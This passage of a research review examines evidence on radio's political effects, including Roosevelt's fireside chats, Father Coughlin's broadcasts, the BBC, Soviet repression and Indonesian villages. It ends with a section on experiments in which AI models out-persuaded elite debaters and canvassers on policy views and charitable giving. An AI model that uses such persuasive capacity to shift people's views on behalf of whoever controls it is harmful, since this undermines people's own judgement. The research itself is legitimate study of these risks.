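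Rich counties had more radios, but relief went mainly to poor counties, so any wealth that Strömberg failed to measure would lead him to underestimate radio's effect on relief. A more serious worry is that politically alert people may have bought radios early and also pressed their governor harder for money. Strömberg could address this for turnout by comparing the same counties in 1920 and 1930, and he still found that about one in ten people who got a radio began to vote. He could not do the same for relief, because the programme ran only once.

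Radio also had a larger effect in rural counties, where daily newspapers were harder to get, which suggests that it increased relief by providing information. Strömberg estimates that radio raised a rural county's relief by 20% compared with an otherwise identical urban county.

Strömberg's study does not consider who spoke on the radio or what they said. It is therefore evidence for an effect of the medium, which brought cheap news to people who had previously had little of it. But the effect also depends on elections, since a governor who cannot lose has no reason to court radio owners. When Strömberg left out the southern states and Washington, where one side usually won by a wide margin, the direct effect of radio rose from 0.55 to 0.72. The difference is well within the margin of error, though it is in the direction the model predicts. Germans also got information from the radio after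 March 1933, but they no longer had an election in which to use it.

### The fireside chat of April 1935

Pedemonte studied whether a single speech could change what people did with their money. In a fireside chat on Sunday 28 April 1935, Roosevelt explained a public works programme that Congress had just approved and the Social Security bill, still before Congress, which would create old-age pensions and unemployment insurance. People who expected this protection might feel less need to save.

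There is no record of who listened, so Pedemonte again used the share of households with a radio in 1930. To measure spending, he used bank debits, the money leaving bank accounts, which the Federal Reserve published every week for about 270 cities. Debits rose and fell with department-store sales, so they are a reasonable proxy for spending on durable goods such as furniture. He compared debits in the four weeks before the speech with those in the four weeks after, and tested whether they rose more in cities where a larger share of households had a radio. He compared cities within the same state, which removes the effect of anything that affected a whole state at once.

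Debits rose more in cities where more households had radios. Between cities one standard deviation (about 15 points) apart in radio ownership, the estimated difference in growth was about 3.4%, which Pedemonte converts into roughly 2% more spending in shops. The estimates imply a difference of 18 to 23% between a city where every household had a radio and one where none did, though no such cities existed.

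Several checks support the result. Debits had not been growing faster in cities with more radios during the three months before the speech. Home ownership, unemployment, the share of older people and newspaper circulation did not predict the rise, though some were closely related to radio ownership. Pedemonte also used woodland, which weakens radio signals, to isolate differences in ownership unrelated to wealth. This gave a larger but much less precise estimate.

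The data are noisy, however. In the slides that accompany Pedemonte's *Fireside Chats*, the estimates are between 0.20 and 0.23 for the two weeks immediately after the speech, and between 0.13 and 0.20 for the two weeks ending in early July, when Roosevelt gave no chat. The July estimates are not statistically significant, but they show how far debits in radio-owning cities could drift for other reasons. It is also unclear why people spent more. One of Pedemonte's explanations is that they bought durable goods before a new payroll tax reduced their income, but Roosevelt did not explicitly mention that tax in the speech.

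Comparing the speech with Roosevelt's other radio speeches holds the speaker and the medium constant. Pedemonte found no effect after the two chats of 1934, in which Roosevelt mostly answered his critics, and a smaller and shorter effect after three other speeches that came closer to announcing policies. So hearing the president's voice does not seem to have been enough. If the result is right, listeners responded to news about their own future income, and radio mattered because many of them had missed that news in print. The *New York Times* observed that the speech contained nothing new to close readers of the big-city newspapers, but that such readers were a small part of the country.

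Pedemonte also reports that Roosevelt's share of the vote grew more between 1932 and 1936 in cities with more radios, by about 2 percentage points for each additional 10 points of radio ownership. This is much weaker evidence, because the election came 18 months after the speech, radio owners had heard hundreds of other political broadcasts by then, and cities with many radios differed from the rest in ways that could have affected their vote.

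### Coughlin's turn against Roosevelt

Coughlin was a parish priest near Detroit who began broadcasting sermons in 1926 and turned to politics when the Depression came. By the mid-1930s he had about 30 million weekly listeners. *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (Wang, 2021) estimates how his broadcasts affected Roosevelt's vote in 1936. An earlier version in Wang's doctoral thesis, *Technology, Media, and Political Change* (2020), describes the method and history in more detail.

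At first Coughlin supported Roosevelt and told listeners that the choice was "Roosevelt or ruin". He turned against the president when Roosevelt did not adopt his proposals on money and banking. By 1936 the slogan was "Roosevelt and ruin", and Coughlin was calling the president a liar under the control of bankers and communists. He helped found the Union Party, which ran a candidate against Roosevelt that year. In the online appendix to *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, Wang classified every mention of Roosevelt in the surviving transcripts. The share of favourable mentions fell from 66% in 1933 to zero in 1936, while the share of hostile mentions rose from zero to almost 80%.

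Wang's first design compares places where people could hear Coughlin well with places where they could not. Coughlin broadcast from 33 stations in 1936, and Wang predicted their signal strength in each county with the same engineering model as the German study. Wang then calculated how strong each signal would have been if the earth were smooth, and adjusted for that. The remaining differences in reception come only from hills and mountains, and much of Germany was too flat to have such differences.

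The main analysis covers 1,978 counties and excludes the South, where Coughlin had no stations and few potential listeners. Roosevelt's share of the vote was 2.4 percentage points lower where the signal was one standard deviation stronger. The table shows how this estimate changes with other samples and adjustments.

| Comparison | Change in Roosevelt's 1936 vote, in percentage points |
|---|---|
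| Counties outside the South | −2.4 |
| Leaving out counties within 100 miles of a Coughlin station | −2.4 |
| Adjusting for New Deal spending in each county | −2.1 |
| Neighbouring counties with very different reception | −1.5 to −2.1 |
| Whole country, including the South | −1.4 (not quite significant) |

The signal did not predict how counties had voted in any presidential election from 1920 to 1932. Similarity between neighbouring counties, which Kelly showed can produce false results, does not seem to be the explanation either. When Wang allowed for it at distances of up to 400 kilometres, the estimate was still more than three times its standard error.

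Wang also calculated reception of NBC and CBS stations that did not carry Coughlin and found that it had no significant effect on Roosevelt's vote. So the loss of votes came from Coughlin's programme, not from radio in general. The result also gives a little reason to doubt that fireside chats won Roosevelt many votes, since the network stations carried them. But most Americans with a set could probably hear the president on some station, so there would be little difference in exposure to measure.

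Wang's second design uses Coughlin's change of side. Like the main German model, it compares each place with itself over time, here in 1932 and 1936:

vote share(i,t) = β × signal(i) × after(t) + county effect(i) + state-by-year effect + other controls + error

Here "after" is 0 in 1932 and 1 in 1936, and signal strength is measured for 1936. Since 25 of the 33 stations had already carried Coughlin in 1933, when he was praising Roosevelt, he did not choose most of them in order to attack the president. In the simplest version, a signal one standard deviation stronger lowered Roosevelt's vote share by about 1.5 points between the two elections, and by somewhat more with additional controls.

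As in the German comparison, the message reversed while the transmitters and most of the listeners stayed the same. In Germany this happened because the stations changed hands, but in the United States Coughlin changed his mind while control of the stations stayed the same. If both results are right, the direction of radio's effect depends on what people say on air, and a change of control matters because it usually changes what they say.

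The American reversal is less complete than it looks. Coughlin privately favoured Roosevelt in 1932, but he thought a priest could not endorse a candidate, and he did not endorse Roosevelt on the air until Roosevelt had won. The design therefore compares an election in which Coughlin endorsed nobody with one in which he attacked the president. No presidential election took place while he was praising Roosevelt on the radio, so nobody knows whether he could have won votes for the president as well as taken them away.

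### A persuasion rate of 28%

Wang estimates that Coughlin persuaded about 28% of his regular listeners who would otherwise have voted for Roosevelt. A standard deviation of signal strength raised the share of people who listened regularly by 12.1 points and lowered Roosevelt's vote by 2.4 points. Without Coughlin, Wang predicts, Roosevelt would have won 70.7% of the vote in these counties, and those were the voters whom Coughlin could take from him. The calculation is

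2.4 / (12.1 × 0.707) = 28%

The standard error is 8.9 points, which gives a range of about 11% to 46% for the rate. In an interview with the American Economic Association, *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), Wang places the rate at the very high end for news media, where most estimates run from 6 to 20%.

The calculation's estimate that Roosevelt would have won 70.7% of the vote in these counties without Coughlin can't be right. He won 58.4%, so the estimate implies that the broadcasts reduced his share by 12.3 points. At 2.4 points per standard deviation of signal, removing that effect would require the signal to fall by about five standard deviations. Regular listening would then have to fall by about 62 points, but only 30.5% of people outside the South listened regularly. If listening can fall only to zero, Roosevelt's vote without Coughlin comes to about 64.5%. This correction makes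 little difference to the persuasion rate, which rises to 31%.

The number of listeners is a larger source of doubt. It comes from a Gallup poll of April 1938, which asked people to recall whether they had listened regularly before the 1936 election. The poll records only each person's state, so Wang had to average the signal over whole states. The count also leaves out occasional listeners and people who heard Coughlin's arguments from a neighbour. If he changed some of their votes too, the rate for regular listeners is too high. The lower bound that Jun and Lee recommend, which requires no assumption about who tunes in, is only 3.4%.

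### Catholics, the Bund and war bonds

Coughlin had more effect where more people shared his Catholic faith. In the quarter of counties with the largest share of Catholics, a signal one standard deviation stronger reduced Roosevelt's vote share by 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2 points elsewhere. Wang puts the persuasion rate in these heavily Catholic counties at 38%. The additional votes there went mostly to small parties, probably Coughlin's own Union Party, whereas elsewhere they went mainly to the Republicans.

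This fits the German finding that the same broadcast has different effects on different audiences, though the reason may not be the same. Catholics did not necessarily agree with Coughlin's economics beforehand, but they may have trusted a priest more, or their parishes may have discussed his talks on Sunday evening. Wang also found a weaker effect in counties where more people could read. In each comparison, Coughlin seems to have reduced Roosevelt's vote in both kinds of county, so neither result is a backfire.

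In the late 1930s, Coughlin became openly anti-Semitic, defended Nazi violence as a response to communism and opposed American involvement in the European war. Wang looked for effects on two kinds of behaviour. The first was the spread of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation that had branches in 54 American cities in 1940, according to FBI records. A city where Coughlin's signal was one standard deviation stronger in 1939 was about 9 percentage points more likely to have a branch, which is a large difference because only about 6% of the cities in the sample had one.

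The timing supports Wang's interpretation. In 1934, when Coughlin was not yet broadcasting much against Jews, branches of the Bund's predecessor, the Friends of New Germany, were no more common in places where people would later hear him well than elsewhere. The estimate still calls for caution because there were few branches, and a handful of cities could change it a good deal.

The other outcome was sales of war bonds, which helped finance the Second World War. Sales per person in 1944 were 17% lower where Coughlin's signal had been one standard deviation stronger in 1939. This result is harder to interpret because Coughlin had been off the air for four years, and war industries had changed local incomes in ways that Wang's controls, which mostly date from 1930, would not capture.

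Roosevelt's losses in Coughlin's territory also persisted, at about 3 points per standard deviation in 1940 and slightly more in 1944. Wang attributes this to a lasting effect of the broadcasts, which is possible, since people who have changed parties once may stay with the new one. But the losses grew after the broadcasts stopped, which could also mean that these counties were moving away from Roosevelt for some other reason.

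### How Coughlin lost his stations

CBS took up Coughlin's programme in 1930 and gave him a national audience. It dropped him a year later, when he refused to moderate his attacks on bankers and the rich. In a system with one network, that would probably have ended his radio career. Instead he bought time from individual stations and built his own network, helped by small donations that listeners posted to him.

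Coughlin seems to have reached more people without CBS than with it. The 33 stations that carried him in 1936 included WLW in Cincinnati, which had special federal permission to broadcast at 500 kilowatts. No other station on his list used more than 50. So in an election year, a station that owed its unusual power to the government was selling time to a man who called the president a liar. By the time he was attacking Jews, all three big networks refused to deal with him, as Time's *Radio* reported. But independent stations still carried him. At one point, according to another report in Time, he was on 45 stations from Maine to Kansas.

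The rule that finally stopped Coughlin came from the stations' trade association, the National Association of Broadcasters, which adopted a code of conduct in 1939. The *NAB Code 1939* (1939) required stations to provide time for public controversies as part of their service. The American Historical Association's *How Far Should the Government Control Radio?* (1946) explains that stations could no longer sell time for that purpose, except during elections. Many people believed the association had written the rule with Coughlin in mind. Its executives expected him to be the first test, according to *Coughlin Programs Face First Test Under Radio Code on Controversial Issues*, a report by the Jewish news agency JTA.

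The code took effect around the start of October. Coughlin's agent offered the stations contracts for another 52 weeks and promised a patriotic "neutrality sermon" that would attack no race or creed. *Broadcasting* reported that most members of the committee in charge of the code thought the code clearly ruled this out. More than forty stations were selling time to Coughlin every week, so they had money at stake. *Code Committee Considers Coughlin Ban* (1939), in the trade newsletter Heinl Report, predicted an appeal if the committee confined him to free discussion programmes.

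The code affected Coughlin gradually because it spared existing contracts, and most of his ran into 1940, as Variety's *On Borrowed Time* (1939) reported. As they expired, too few stations would sign new ones, and he left the air in the spring of 1940. The association called this "a real milestone in self regulation". JTA's *N.A.B. Hails Barring of Coughlin by Radio Stations* reported that the association attributed the outcome to the stations' voluntary adherence to the code. The association denied having contacted any station about him, apart from one committee statement on his proposed political broadcasts.

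The Catholic Church had less to do with Coughlin's loss of his radio stations than some accounts suggest. In Wang's chronology, his superiors ordered him to give up either politics or the priesthood only in 1942, two years after he had lost the stations. They may have pressed him privately before then, but he was still broadcasting every week in the autumn of 1939. Roosevelt's administration also acted late. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, it silenced him in print by using the Espionage Act of 1917, a law unrelated to broadcasting, to bar his newspaper from the mail.

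Broadcasters disagreed about whether the code was fair. WJR in Detroit, where Coughlin's programme originated, and WGAR in Cleveland attacked it as a violation of free speech. The American Civil Liberties Union defended it, arguing that selling time for controversy favoured whoever had the most money, as Broadcasting's *First Code Act Brings NAB Discord* (1939) reported. WJR's free-speech argument was weakened by its own conduct, because it had recently refused to let a Unitarian minister, Walton Cole, use its station to answer Coughlin, according to JTA's *Civil Liberties Union Defends Radio Code*. The equal-opportunity rule did not help Cole because it applied only to candidates.

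### Did competing stations protect democracy?

The best argument that competition between networks mattered is that nobody could exclude an opponent from the whole system. Roosevelt could reach the country despite hostile newspaper owners, and Coughlin could attack Roosevelt without access to CBS. An American president who wanted to keep opponents off the air, as Hitler did in February 1933, would have had to take over hundreds of stations with many different owners and defend the takeover in court.

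The stations were not independent of the government, however, since their federal licences gave them a reason to please whoever was in power. Giving the president free time is consistent with that motive, but it is weak evidence for it, because a network would have wanted the country's most famous speaker anyway. WLW's example suggests that dependence on a licence did not always lead to obedience, at least while Coughlin was a paying customer.

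Having a variety of owners also did not guarantee a variety of speakers. Critics complained that the owners kept labour and radical speakers off the air, which the law allowed. After the code of 1939, a union that wanted to defend a strike could no longer buy time from a station that followed the code, and had to hope for a free slot from managers who might well take the employer's side. None of the three studies measures how often stations turned such speakers away.

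The code also shows that separate owners can act as one. In Besley and Prat's model of media capture, having many outlets protects the news only if they act separately. In 1931 Coughlin could turn from CBS to other stations because they made their own decisions. By 1940 most of them were following a common rule. They used it against Coughlin, who was spreading hatred of Jews, and it came from a trade association that could not imprison anyone. But a government that wanted a critic off the air would have found it easier to deal with one committee than with forty station managers. One critic of the code warned in *Broadcasting* that it would damage freedom and invite more government regulation.

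A more basic objection is that open access let Coughlin on the air. Weimar's rules would have excluded him as a partisan speaker. American stations sold him time for almost a decade after CBS had dropped him, and if Wang's estimates are right, he reduced the president's vote and helped a pro-Nazi organisation to grow. Rival broadcasts may not have corrected what he told people, because competition between stations cannot do much for listeners who hear only one side. Wang found that in 1939, people in states with a stronger Coughlin signal were much less likely to follow radio news or read a daily newspaper regularly. However, that result compares whole states and is implausibly large, with regular news listening 30 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in signal strength.

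Coughlin never came close to power. Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states in 1936, and Wang calculates that he would have lost only one more, New Hampshire, if Coughlin's signal had been one standard deviation stronger everywhere. The same calculation for 1944 has Roosevelt losing to the Republican Thomas Dewey by 316 electoral votes to 215. That figure depends on the doubtful assumption that Coughlin still caused the whole difference four years after leaving the air. Even if it is correct, Dewey's victory would have been an ordinary change of government.

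This points to another explanation for why American democracy survived, in which the structure of radio mattered less than other factors. About four-fifths of the votes that Coughlin took from Roosevelt in 1936 went to the Republicans, an established party that accepted elections, and his own Union Party won no states. Under Germany's proportional system, the Nazis had won seats in parliament with only 2.6% of the vote, while a party of that size would win nothing in an American presidential election. The United States also had a much older constitution and a president with a large majority, whereas the Weimar Republic was little more than a decade old and many of its leading politicians wanted to replace it. With those advantages, American democracy might well have survived a state radio monopoly, as British democracy did.

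The German record fits this explanation too. The Nazis became the largest party while the radio was against them, and they gained control of it through a presidential appointment. If many different owners had run Germany's radio stations in 1930, some would probably have sold airtime to Hitler. Adena and colleagues' estimates suggest that this would have helped him, at least in the short run. But such a system would have been harder for him to take over in 1933. We can only guess which effect would have mattered more.

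No study here isolates the effect of ownership structure. The United States had only one broadcasting system at a time, so researchers cannot compare American voters under competing networks with American voters under a monopoly. Strömberg and Pedemonte measure the effects of more people having radios, while Wang measures the effects of more people being able to hear Coughlin. A closer test would compare counties that could receive only one station with counties that could receive several under different owners, and ask whether Coughlin persuaded fewer people in the second group. His contracts also ended at different times in different places, so researchers might be able to test whether his influence faded sooner where he lost his station sooner. Neither comparison would show what effect a state monopoly would have had in the United States.

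## Evidence from other countries: public monopoly, foreign broadcasts and Soviet repression

Britain remained a democracy while one organisation controlled its radio, so such a monopoly need not lead to dictatorship. Other things may have protected Britain, though, so its example does not show that monopoly is safe.

### The BBC's monopoly

Radio manufacturers founded the British Broadcasting Company in 1922. On 1 January 1927 a public body, the British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC), replaced it under a ten-year royal charter. The government chose the BBC's governors, and listeners funded the corporation through an annual licence fee of ten shillings. Ministers stayed out of everyday programme decisions more by custom than by law. The BBC's operating licence allowed the government to forbid any broadcast, require official announcements and take over the stations in an emergency.

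British ministers therefore had legal powers over radio nearly as strong as those Papen's government took in Germany in 1932. They used these powers mainly to keep controversy off the air. Until 1928 the BBC could not broadcast on controversial subjects, much like German stations in the same years. After that it could carry political argument but could not give opinions of its own, and it relied heavily on the party leaderships to choose speakers. This shut out dissenters such as Winston Churchill, who tried for years to get airtime to oppose his own party's policy on India.

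Like Weimar radio, the BBC protected the political centre by keeping the extremes off the air. In 1935 it planned talks by the Communist leader Harry Pollitt and the fascist leader Oswald Mosley. The Foreign Office objected, ministers pressed the BBC to withdraw the talks without revealing their involvement, and the BBC gave up the plan.

The important difference was that the main opposition parties could speak on the BBC. Labour had governed twice in the 1920s, and politicians on both sides could expect to be out of office again, so they had reason to accept rules for sharing airtime. The charter's fixed term and the licence fee made it harder for a government to punish the BBC for a single programme. Newspapers and Parliament could also expose a minister who abused his powers.

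These restraints were weakest when a government felt threatened. During the general strike of 1926, the BBC's predecessor refused to let the Labour leader, Ramsay MacDonald, speak, and for several days it kept the Archbishop of Canterbury's appeal for compromise off the air. A government determined to stay in power illegally could probably have taken over British radio as quickly as Hitler took over German radio. Britain had no such government in these years, so its record is weak evidence of how well the charter would have restrained one.

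### The BBC and the Italian resistance

A government that controls every station in its territory still does not control everything its citizens can hear. During the Second World War, the BBC broadcast to Italy and Germany in Italian and German, so listeners could use the same receiver to hear both domestic stations and one their government did not control. Both regimes banned listening to the BBC and tried to jam its signal.

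German forces occupied northern and central Italy from September 1943 with the support of Italian fascists. Small brigades of armed partisans resisted them. The BBC's Italian service broadcast for more than four hours a day, carrying news, propaganda against the regime and coded messages to the partisans. A sentence such as "The hen laid an egg" could mean that a supply drop would go ahead, but only the brigade it was meant for would know this.

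In *War of the Waves*, Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues (2020) used sunspots to measure the effects of these broadcasts. The BBC's medium-wave signal reached Italy at night by reflecting off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere. More sunspots generally made reception worse, but by different amounts in different places. The BBC could not predict these changes, and its medium-wave transmitters stayed the same throughout the period. The researchers estimated monthly reception in 5,873 municipalities, then tested whether resistance increased where reception had improved more than elsewhere.

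No monthly records of partisan activity exist for individual municipalities, so the study instead counted violent episodes in which German or fascist forces responded to resistance and killed or injured at least one Italian. The average was 0.051 episodes per municipality per month, or about one every 20 months. A signal one standard deviation (5.4 decibels) stronger was associated with 0.157 more episodes, an increase of about three times the average.

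That figure probably overstates the differences that sunspots caused. The standard deviation covers all the variation in the data, much of which comes from the seasons and from northern Italy being closer to Britain. The analysis removes both, and the remaining changes in reception must have been much smaller than 5.4 decibels.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. When Gagliarducci and colleagues replaced the actual sunspot data with data from later decades, only about one in a thousand random assignments produced an effect as large. Reception also had no significant effect on violence unrelated to the resistance, such as racial attacks or killings by retreating troops.

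"War of the Waves" concludes that the BBC helped existing fighters coordinate but did little to win new supporters. The effect appeared at about the same time as reception improved, and good reception in earlier months made no difference. The effect was stronger around the liberation, when partisan attacks were most useful to the Allies, and weaker in months when the Allies bombed German-held infrastructure nearby, possibly because the BBC had warned partisans to stay away. Stations that carried only propaganda, whether fascist or Allied, had little detectable effect.

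Two of the results fit this explanation less well than the study suggests. If radio worked by directing partisan brigades, it should have mattered much less where no brigade was ever active, but the estimated effect was 0.028 episodes per decibel there and 0.030 where brigades were active. The true difference may be larger, because brigades moved around and the maps of their activity are rough.

The other result is that better BBC reception during the war did not predict the vote for any party in the 1946 election. Gagliarducci and colleagues take this as a sign that the broadcasts had no lasting influence on opinion, though they acknowledge that it is only a correlation. The estimate for the Communists is 0.3 percentage points per decibel, with a standard error of 2.8. This is consistent with an effect of five points in either direction, so the result is almost no evidence against persuasion.

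### Bombs and broadcasts in Germany

In *Bombs, Broadcasts and Resistance*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2020) studied resistance among Germans, who had no partisan army to join. They used the records of the People's Court, where committed Nazi judges tried political cases. VoxEU's *How Allied bombing and propaganda undermined German morale during WWII* puts the number of cases at 640, with about 2,000 defendants. The offences ranged from defeatist remarks and leaflets to the July 1944 plot to kill Hitler. The researchers recorded when and where the resistance in each case had begun, and compared 936 towns in 1943 and 1944.

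Adena and colleagues predicted BBC reception from the power and location of the transmitters in south-east England and the terrain between them and the listeners. To estimate the effect of bombing, they used variation in wind. Strong winds reduced the distance that loaded bombers could fly, so the Allies tended to bomb closer targets on windy days, a choice unrelated to how people there felt about Hitler.

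The BBC had little effect by itself. Reception one standard deviation better was associated with 0.32% more resistance, a result significant only at the 10% level. Doubling the tonnage of bombs was associated with 4.8% more new cases on average. Where BBC reception was best, the figure was 8.3%, and where it was worst, it was close to zero. (These percentages refer to one plus the number of cases, a common way to include towns with none, so they do not translate directly into additional cases.)

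The proposed explanation is that the bombing confirmed what the BBC reported. German radio said the war was going well, but people in bombed cities could see that Allied aircraft were getting through. The BBC had also earned some trust by admitting British defeats. In an American survey of more than 3,700 Germans in 1945, people in cities with better reception were more likely to say they had listened to broadcasts from London and to consider German information biased. If this explanation is right, the audience's predisposition mattered a great deal, but events could change it quickly.

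The combined effect of bombs and broadcasts may partly reflect other differences between western and eastern Germany, because the BBC's signal strength depended largely on distance from England. The court also defined resistance broadly. Someone who repeated BBC news to a neighbour could be tried for defeatism, so better reception could produce more cases without making anyone more willing to sabotage the war.

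The Italian and German results differ on whether foreign radio changed minds. Adena and colleagues suggest that Italy had too few listeners for it to do so. Italy had about a million radio sets in 1944, while Germany had more than 16 million in 1943. Italy also had organised brigades that could act on instructions. The BBC does not seem to have turned a passive population against its rulers in either country. A state monopoly could therefore remain useful to the regime without blocking every foreign station, as long as the police could punish people who acted on what they heard.

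### Radio and arrests in the Soviet Union

Most of the evidence so far concerns radio's effect on listeners' opinions or votes. In the Soviet Union, which had no competitive elections, radio may also have helped the state to persecute its citizens. *Transmitting Terror* (Mehmood, Prokhorskoy and Voth, 2026) compares arrests in 717 counties between 1920 and 1940, using a database of about two million victims of political repression compiled by the Russian human rights organisation Memorial.

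Soviet stations broadcast on long waves, and wired loudspeakers in workplaces, streets and communal flats relayed the programme. By the 1930s most people could hear only one programme. Gehlbach, in *Radio and Repression in Stalin’s Soviet Union*, adds that household loudspeakers had no volume control and that many people switched them off at night.

Long waves travel along the ground and pass over mountains, so the usual comparison of places in front of and behind a ridge would not work. But how quickly they weaken depends on how well the ground conducts electricity, so two counties at the same distance from a transmitter can receive it differently because of the soil and water in between. According to a Soviet radio journal of 1931, the planners ignored this, using one average conductivity for the whole country and drawing each station's coverage as a circle. They could therefore hardly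 have used the resulting differences in reception to target disloyal counties.

The study gives the example of two neighbouring Siberian counties in 1937, Kanskii and Krasnoyarskii. Each had about 94,000 people, but the predicted radio signal was much stronger in Kanskii. Kanskii had 254 recorded cases of repression, and Krasnoyarskii had 64.

Mehmood and colleagues report that, across the country, a signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with about 40% more arrests. The share of arrested people who were executed was also about 1.2 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 6.8%. These estimates compare each county with itself as the network grew, so they also depend on where and when the state built transmitters. A separate analysis that used only terrain's effect on the signal gave similar results.

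The exact figures need checking, because several do not agree within the February 2026 text.

| Change with stronger radio signal | Abstract or introduction | Results section |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests | 33% to 40% more | 40% more, but the printed coefficient implies about 3.5% |
| Recruitment to the secret police | 30% fewer recruits | 45% fewer places supplying recruits |
| Secret police officers purged | about 120% more | about 40% more |
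| Prisoners released at sentencing | 38% fewer | no significant change |

The most important discrepancy is in the estimate for arrests. The text gives a coefficient of 0.0081 per decibel and a standard deviation of 4.215 decibels, which imply about 3.5% more arrests per standard deviation. The 40% figure would require a coefficient of about 0.081. A misplaced decimal point is the most likely explanation, since the study's estimate for the years after 1931 is even larger. Mehmood and colleagues kept the figure of about 40% in the abstract of their June 2026 version.

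The study also attributes between 150,000 and 200,000 of the 725,000 executions to radio. This range is the study's estimate of how many executions a one-standard-deviation increase in signal everywhere would have added, not how many people would have lived if the Soviet Union had had no radio.

### How broadcasts could help the police

Mehmood and colleagues argue that radio made repression easier to organise. Officials and citizens across the country heard on the central programme, on the same day, which groups were now enemies and how urgently to look for them. A local policeman knew what the leaders in Moscow expected, and so did his neighbours and superiors, so they could notice if he was slow to act.

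Several results fit this account. Radio had more effect in counties far from Moscow and Leningrad, where the central government had the most to gain from a faster way of giving instructions, and less effect near labour camps, where the state was already strong. In regions with better reception, the NKVD, the secret police, drew recruits from fewer places, and more of its officers were purged or demoted. Closer supervision would explain why the job became less attractive, whereas greater enthusiasm for the regime alone should have made recruitment easier.

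After Stalin's death, Soviet authorities reviewed many cases and cleared some of the victims. They cleared about 35% of those repressed in the quarter of counties with the best radio reception, and about 25% in the quarter with the worst. This suggests that radio also made the arrests less accurate, but Gehlbach doubts that the people cleared were any less "guilty" than the others. Because the authorities arrested people to meet quotas, the difference may reflect which files officials later chose to reopen more than who was guilty.

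These results don't rule out persuasion. The study has no count of denunciations, and listeners who believed that saboteurs were everywhere would have reported more of their neighbours. Counties with better reception also produced about 10% more people who later had entries in the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia*, which Mehmood and colleagues interpret as a sign that radio spread the official ideology. As with denunciations under the Nazis, the same broadcast could convince some people while others took it as permission to act. The NKVD results are the best reason to think that persuasion was not the only cause.

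The Soviet case also offers some evidence on concentration of control, which the German elections could not provide. In 1931 a new committee centralised programming and the expansion of the network. The Communist Party controlled the country before and after, so the political direction of the broadcasts presumably changed little. The link between radio and arrests was weak before 1931 and strong afterwards. Centralisation could explain this change, but so could a larger audience and a more violent state, because transmitter power also grew rapidly from 1931 and the later period includes the mass terror of 1937 and 1938.

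### Indonesian villages and the time spent listening

In all these cases, someone was using radio for a political purpose. The clearest evidence for an effect of the medium itself comes from the Indonesian island of Java, where political slant was mostly irrelevant. Olken (2009), in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, surveyed more than 600 villages there in 2003 and 2004. Mountains blocked television signals to some villages but not to others nearby. Most private channels carried soap operas, films and other entertainment, and national broadcasts rarely mentioned any particular village.

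For each extra channel a village could receive, people spent about 14 more minutes a day on television and radio, split equally between the two. The village also had about 7% fewer social groups, or 12 or 13 fewer in a typical village with 179. Adults took part in about 4% fewer kinds of activity, such as neighbourhood associations, school committees and savings clubs, and reported trusting other people less.

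Olken checked this using the spread of private television, which began outside the capital in 1993. Across rural Indonesia, each channel added between the early 1990s and 2003 reduced by 2.4 percentage points the chance that a person took part in any social group over a three-month period. Long-standing differences in sociability between places would not explain that change.

The obvious mechanism is that people who watch soap operas at home have less time for meetings. The decline in trust suggests another mechanism as well, though people may also come to trust their neighbours less because they meet them less. The study cannot separate the effects of radio and television, because villages with good reception of one usually had good reception of the other. Radio may well have had the smaller effect, since people can listen while they work or talk.

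The effect did not depend on political slant, but it probably depended on the programmes being enjoyable, since a dull channel would have kept fewer people at home. The distinction between slant and entertainment also helps explain a more surprising result from a 2009 study by Kern and Hainmueller, which Gagliarducci and colleagues cite. West German television, which the East German government did not control, increased East Germans' support for that government, mostly because it entertained them and so made them more content to live under the regime.

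Adena and colleagues cite Satyanath and colleagues (2017), who argue that Germany's dense network of clubs and associations helped Nazi ideas spread before 1933. If radio also kept Germans away from meetings, it could therefore have slowed the Nazis' rise. But radio's effect reversed after Hitler took power, so any such slowing was smaller than the effect of the change in programmes.

Olken also found that lower participation did not always have political consequences. Every village in the survey was building a road with public money and held open meetings to plan the work and check the accounts. Where reception was better, fewer people attended, but about as many spoke. Olken sent engineers to dig samples from the finished roads and estimate the roads' real cost. Villages with more channels lost no more money to corruption than the others.

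## Experiments on how persuasive AI is

Unlike radio, a conversational AI model can answer each person's objections. This makes it closer to the two-way medium that Brecht wanted, although one party is a program whose behavior somebody else decides. Several groups of researchers have measured what happens when whoever controls the program tells it to change people's political views. They can assign people to conversations at random, so their experiments establish cause and effect more firmly than any of the radio studies. It is much less certain that the effects would be as large outside an experiment.

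### AI against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations, comparing the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time with human persuaders. In the first three, paid participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a partner who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or an AI model. A comparison group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

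The human persuaders included 56 debaters and 19 canvassers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

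| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points on the 0–100 scale | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI models therefore moved opinion by about 13 points. Their lead over the debaters was 4.6 points, or 6.0 if the debaters are compared only with the AI conversations in their own experiment. No individual persuader in the first two experiments did better than the AI average.

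Forty-three debaters then came back for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 50% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be due to chance.

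In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised funds for seven years. Canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

### Length, speed and the number of claims

A debater's typical message had 54 words and took a minute and a half to write. The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. To test whether this difference explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed in some conversations. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

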